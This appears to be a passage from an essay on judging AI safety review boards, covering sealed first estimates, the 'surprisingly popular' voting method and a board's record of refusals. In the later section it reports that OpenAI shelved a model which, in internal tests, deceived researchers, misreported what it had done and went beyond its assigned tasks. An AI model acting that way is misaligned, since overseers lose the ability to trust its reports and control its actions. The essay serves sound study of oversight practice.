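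The idea resembles the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s to combine expert forecasts. Experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. A coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts can then revise their answers, usually over several rounds. Anonymity gives junior experts less reason to defer to senior ones. Simultaneous voting at the FDA also keeps votes separate, but members have already heard one another talk. In a pre-mortem, people also write alone, but they list reasons for failure without estimating how likely it is.

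The size of the change during discussion can be informative. Suppose everyone started from even odds before seeing any evidence.

| First estimates | Final estimates | A likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All nine at 60% | All at 97% | They had separate evidence and shared it |
| All nine at 60% | All at 60% | They had the same evidence, or didn't compare what they had |
| Eight at 60%, the chair at 95% | All at 95% | They followed the chair, or the chair knew everything they knew and more |

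In the last row, nine people who had separate evidence and shared all of it would have reached 99.8%. The reviewers instead stopped exactly at the chair's figure, which is a reason to look at what they wrote. If one reviewer's first answer mentioned a failed test, the record should show that somebody reran the test or explained the failure. If the reviewer only stopped mentioning the failure, the company should treat the objection as still open.

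Convergence doesn't prove that any reviewer gave in to pressure, because honest discussion produces it too. The Delphi method can produce agreement without anyone learning anything, since seeing the group's average gives people a reason to move towards it. Sealing the reviewers' judgments also can't reveal a flaw in evidence that all nine have read.

Anthropic did something similar when it published both the first and the final answers to its staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* quotes the results of a later survey, on Claude Mythos Preview. One of 18 people said the model could already replace a junior researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so within three months with better supporting software. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall after "a clarifying dialogue", as they had the last time, but it didn't hold one, so the first answers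 stood. It said it had relied mainly on its everyday experience with the model. A fuller check would include publishing both sets of answers and the reason for each change.

Sealing reviewers' first judgements requires little more than a form and some reading time before the meeting. The method can fail if reviewers talk beforehand, if they all write a cautious 70% that will look reasonable whatever happens, or if the company circulates a draft conclusion before they write their estimates. None of the release procedures described earlier includes sealed estimates.

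### Asking reviewers how the others will vote

A company can also ask each reviewer to predict how the reviewers will vote. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one that is more popular than people predicted.

Their main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes, because they know it is a large and historic city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they realise that many others will get it wrong. The average prediction for "yes" is therefore very high, and the actual vote falls short of it, so the correct answer, "no", is more popular than people predicted.

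The same thing could happen in a safety review if a fault is visible only to specialists. Suppose that 90% of reviewers approve a safe system and 60% approve one with a subtle fault. The reviewers know these rates and initially consider the two cases equally likely. A reviewer who sees nothing wrong should then put the chance that the system is safe at 60% and expect 78% of reviewers to approve it. For a reviewer who sees the fault, these figures are 20% and 66%.

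| Vote | Actual approval | Average prediction | Surprisingly popular answer | Probability that the system is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 100% | 78% | Safe | 97% |
| 8–1 | 89% | 77% | Safe | 86% |
| 7–2 | 78% | 75% | Safe | 52% |
| 6–3 | 67% | 74% | Unsafe | 15% |

The last column is calculated with Bayes' rule and agrees with the surprisingly popular answer in every row. After a 6–3 vote, the majority is probably wrong, because three objections are far more common when there is a fault. A company that asked for predictions could learn this without knowing the 90% and 60% rates itself.

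Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, and it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The art questions are the most relevant to safety reviews. Professionals knew that expensive works are rare, so most of them guessed low. When a work was worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it was expensive, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. They had all relied on the same background fact, and the vote counted it once for each of them. Safety reviewers who all know that most earlier models turned out fine could make the same mistake.

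This method can't overturn a unanimous verdict. Approval of 100% can't fall short of any prediction, so after a 9–0 vote the surprisingly popular answer can't be "unsafe". The predictions may still be useful if the company asks for them before anyone opens the file. If all nine reviewers expect a 9–0 approval of a model they know nothing about, the approvals add little, on Barnett's view of predictable agreement.

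The method is also easy to manipulate on a small panel. After the 6–3 vote above, a reviewer who wanted the release could have predicted 0% approval instead of 78%. That would have lowered the average prediction to 65%, just under the actual 67%, and changed the answer to "safe". Prelec and colleagues suggest a scoring system that rewards honest answers and accurate predictions, but a reviewer who cares mainly about the launch may ignore the score. The method needs only one more question on the form, but the release procedures described earlier don't include it.

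### Whether the board has ever said no

A company can check a board's past decisions to see whether it approves everything, which would make its approvals worthless as evidence. But a board may also have approved every model it saw because they were all safe.

Suppose a good board would refuse 80% of unsafe models and no safe ones. If one in five of the models it reviews is unsafe, it would approve twenty in a row only 3% of the time, so twenty straight approvals would be a strong sign that the board isn't doing its job. If only one in a hundred is unsafe, even a good board would approve all twenty 85% of the time.

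OpenAI has refused to release at least one model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed on September 28 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. A Chinese summary of the same report, *消息称 OpenAI 取消发布 AI 模型 GPT‑6.1 Astra* (杨, 2026), adds that the model sometimes misreported what it had done and carried on without the user's permission. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

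The decision came shortly before OpenAI's developer conference, where the company usually announces new products, so it was probably expensive. It shows that OpenAI's reviews can stop a release, which makes its later approvals more informative than those of a company that has never refused anything. But these faults had shown up in testing, so the refusal reveals little about how OpenAI's reviewers would handle a fault the tests missed. None of these accounts gives the individual verdicts, so we can't tell whether the reviewers were unanimous.

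A delay is weaker evidence than a refusal. In August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had expanded its safety testing of an earlier Astra model, which came out in September. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI also paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer. These steps caused delays and led to stricter controls, but a board that always approves in the end may only be deciding when to proceed. OpenAI says it now also has an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use, and it would be useful to know how many models it blocks.

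A useful record would also include approvals that the company later regretted. Before Anthropic let its staff use Mythos Preview as an agent, a team spent 24 hours running about a dozen checks, found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. According to the system card that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic later concluded that the checks hadn't tested the model hard enough on long tasks, partly because the short deadline had encouraged the team to look for blatant failures.

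Keeping a record of a board's refusals takes almost no effort, but a company can make the record look better by refusing a model it never meant to sell or by counting delays as refusals. A strict board may also have few refusals because developers stop sending it bad models. The FDA's advisory committees are easier to judge, since their votes are public and include many rejections. A new AI safety board has no such history, but the company can start one by sending the board a model with a deliberately planted fault.
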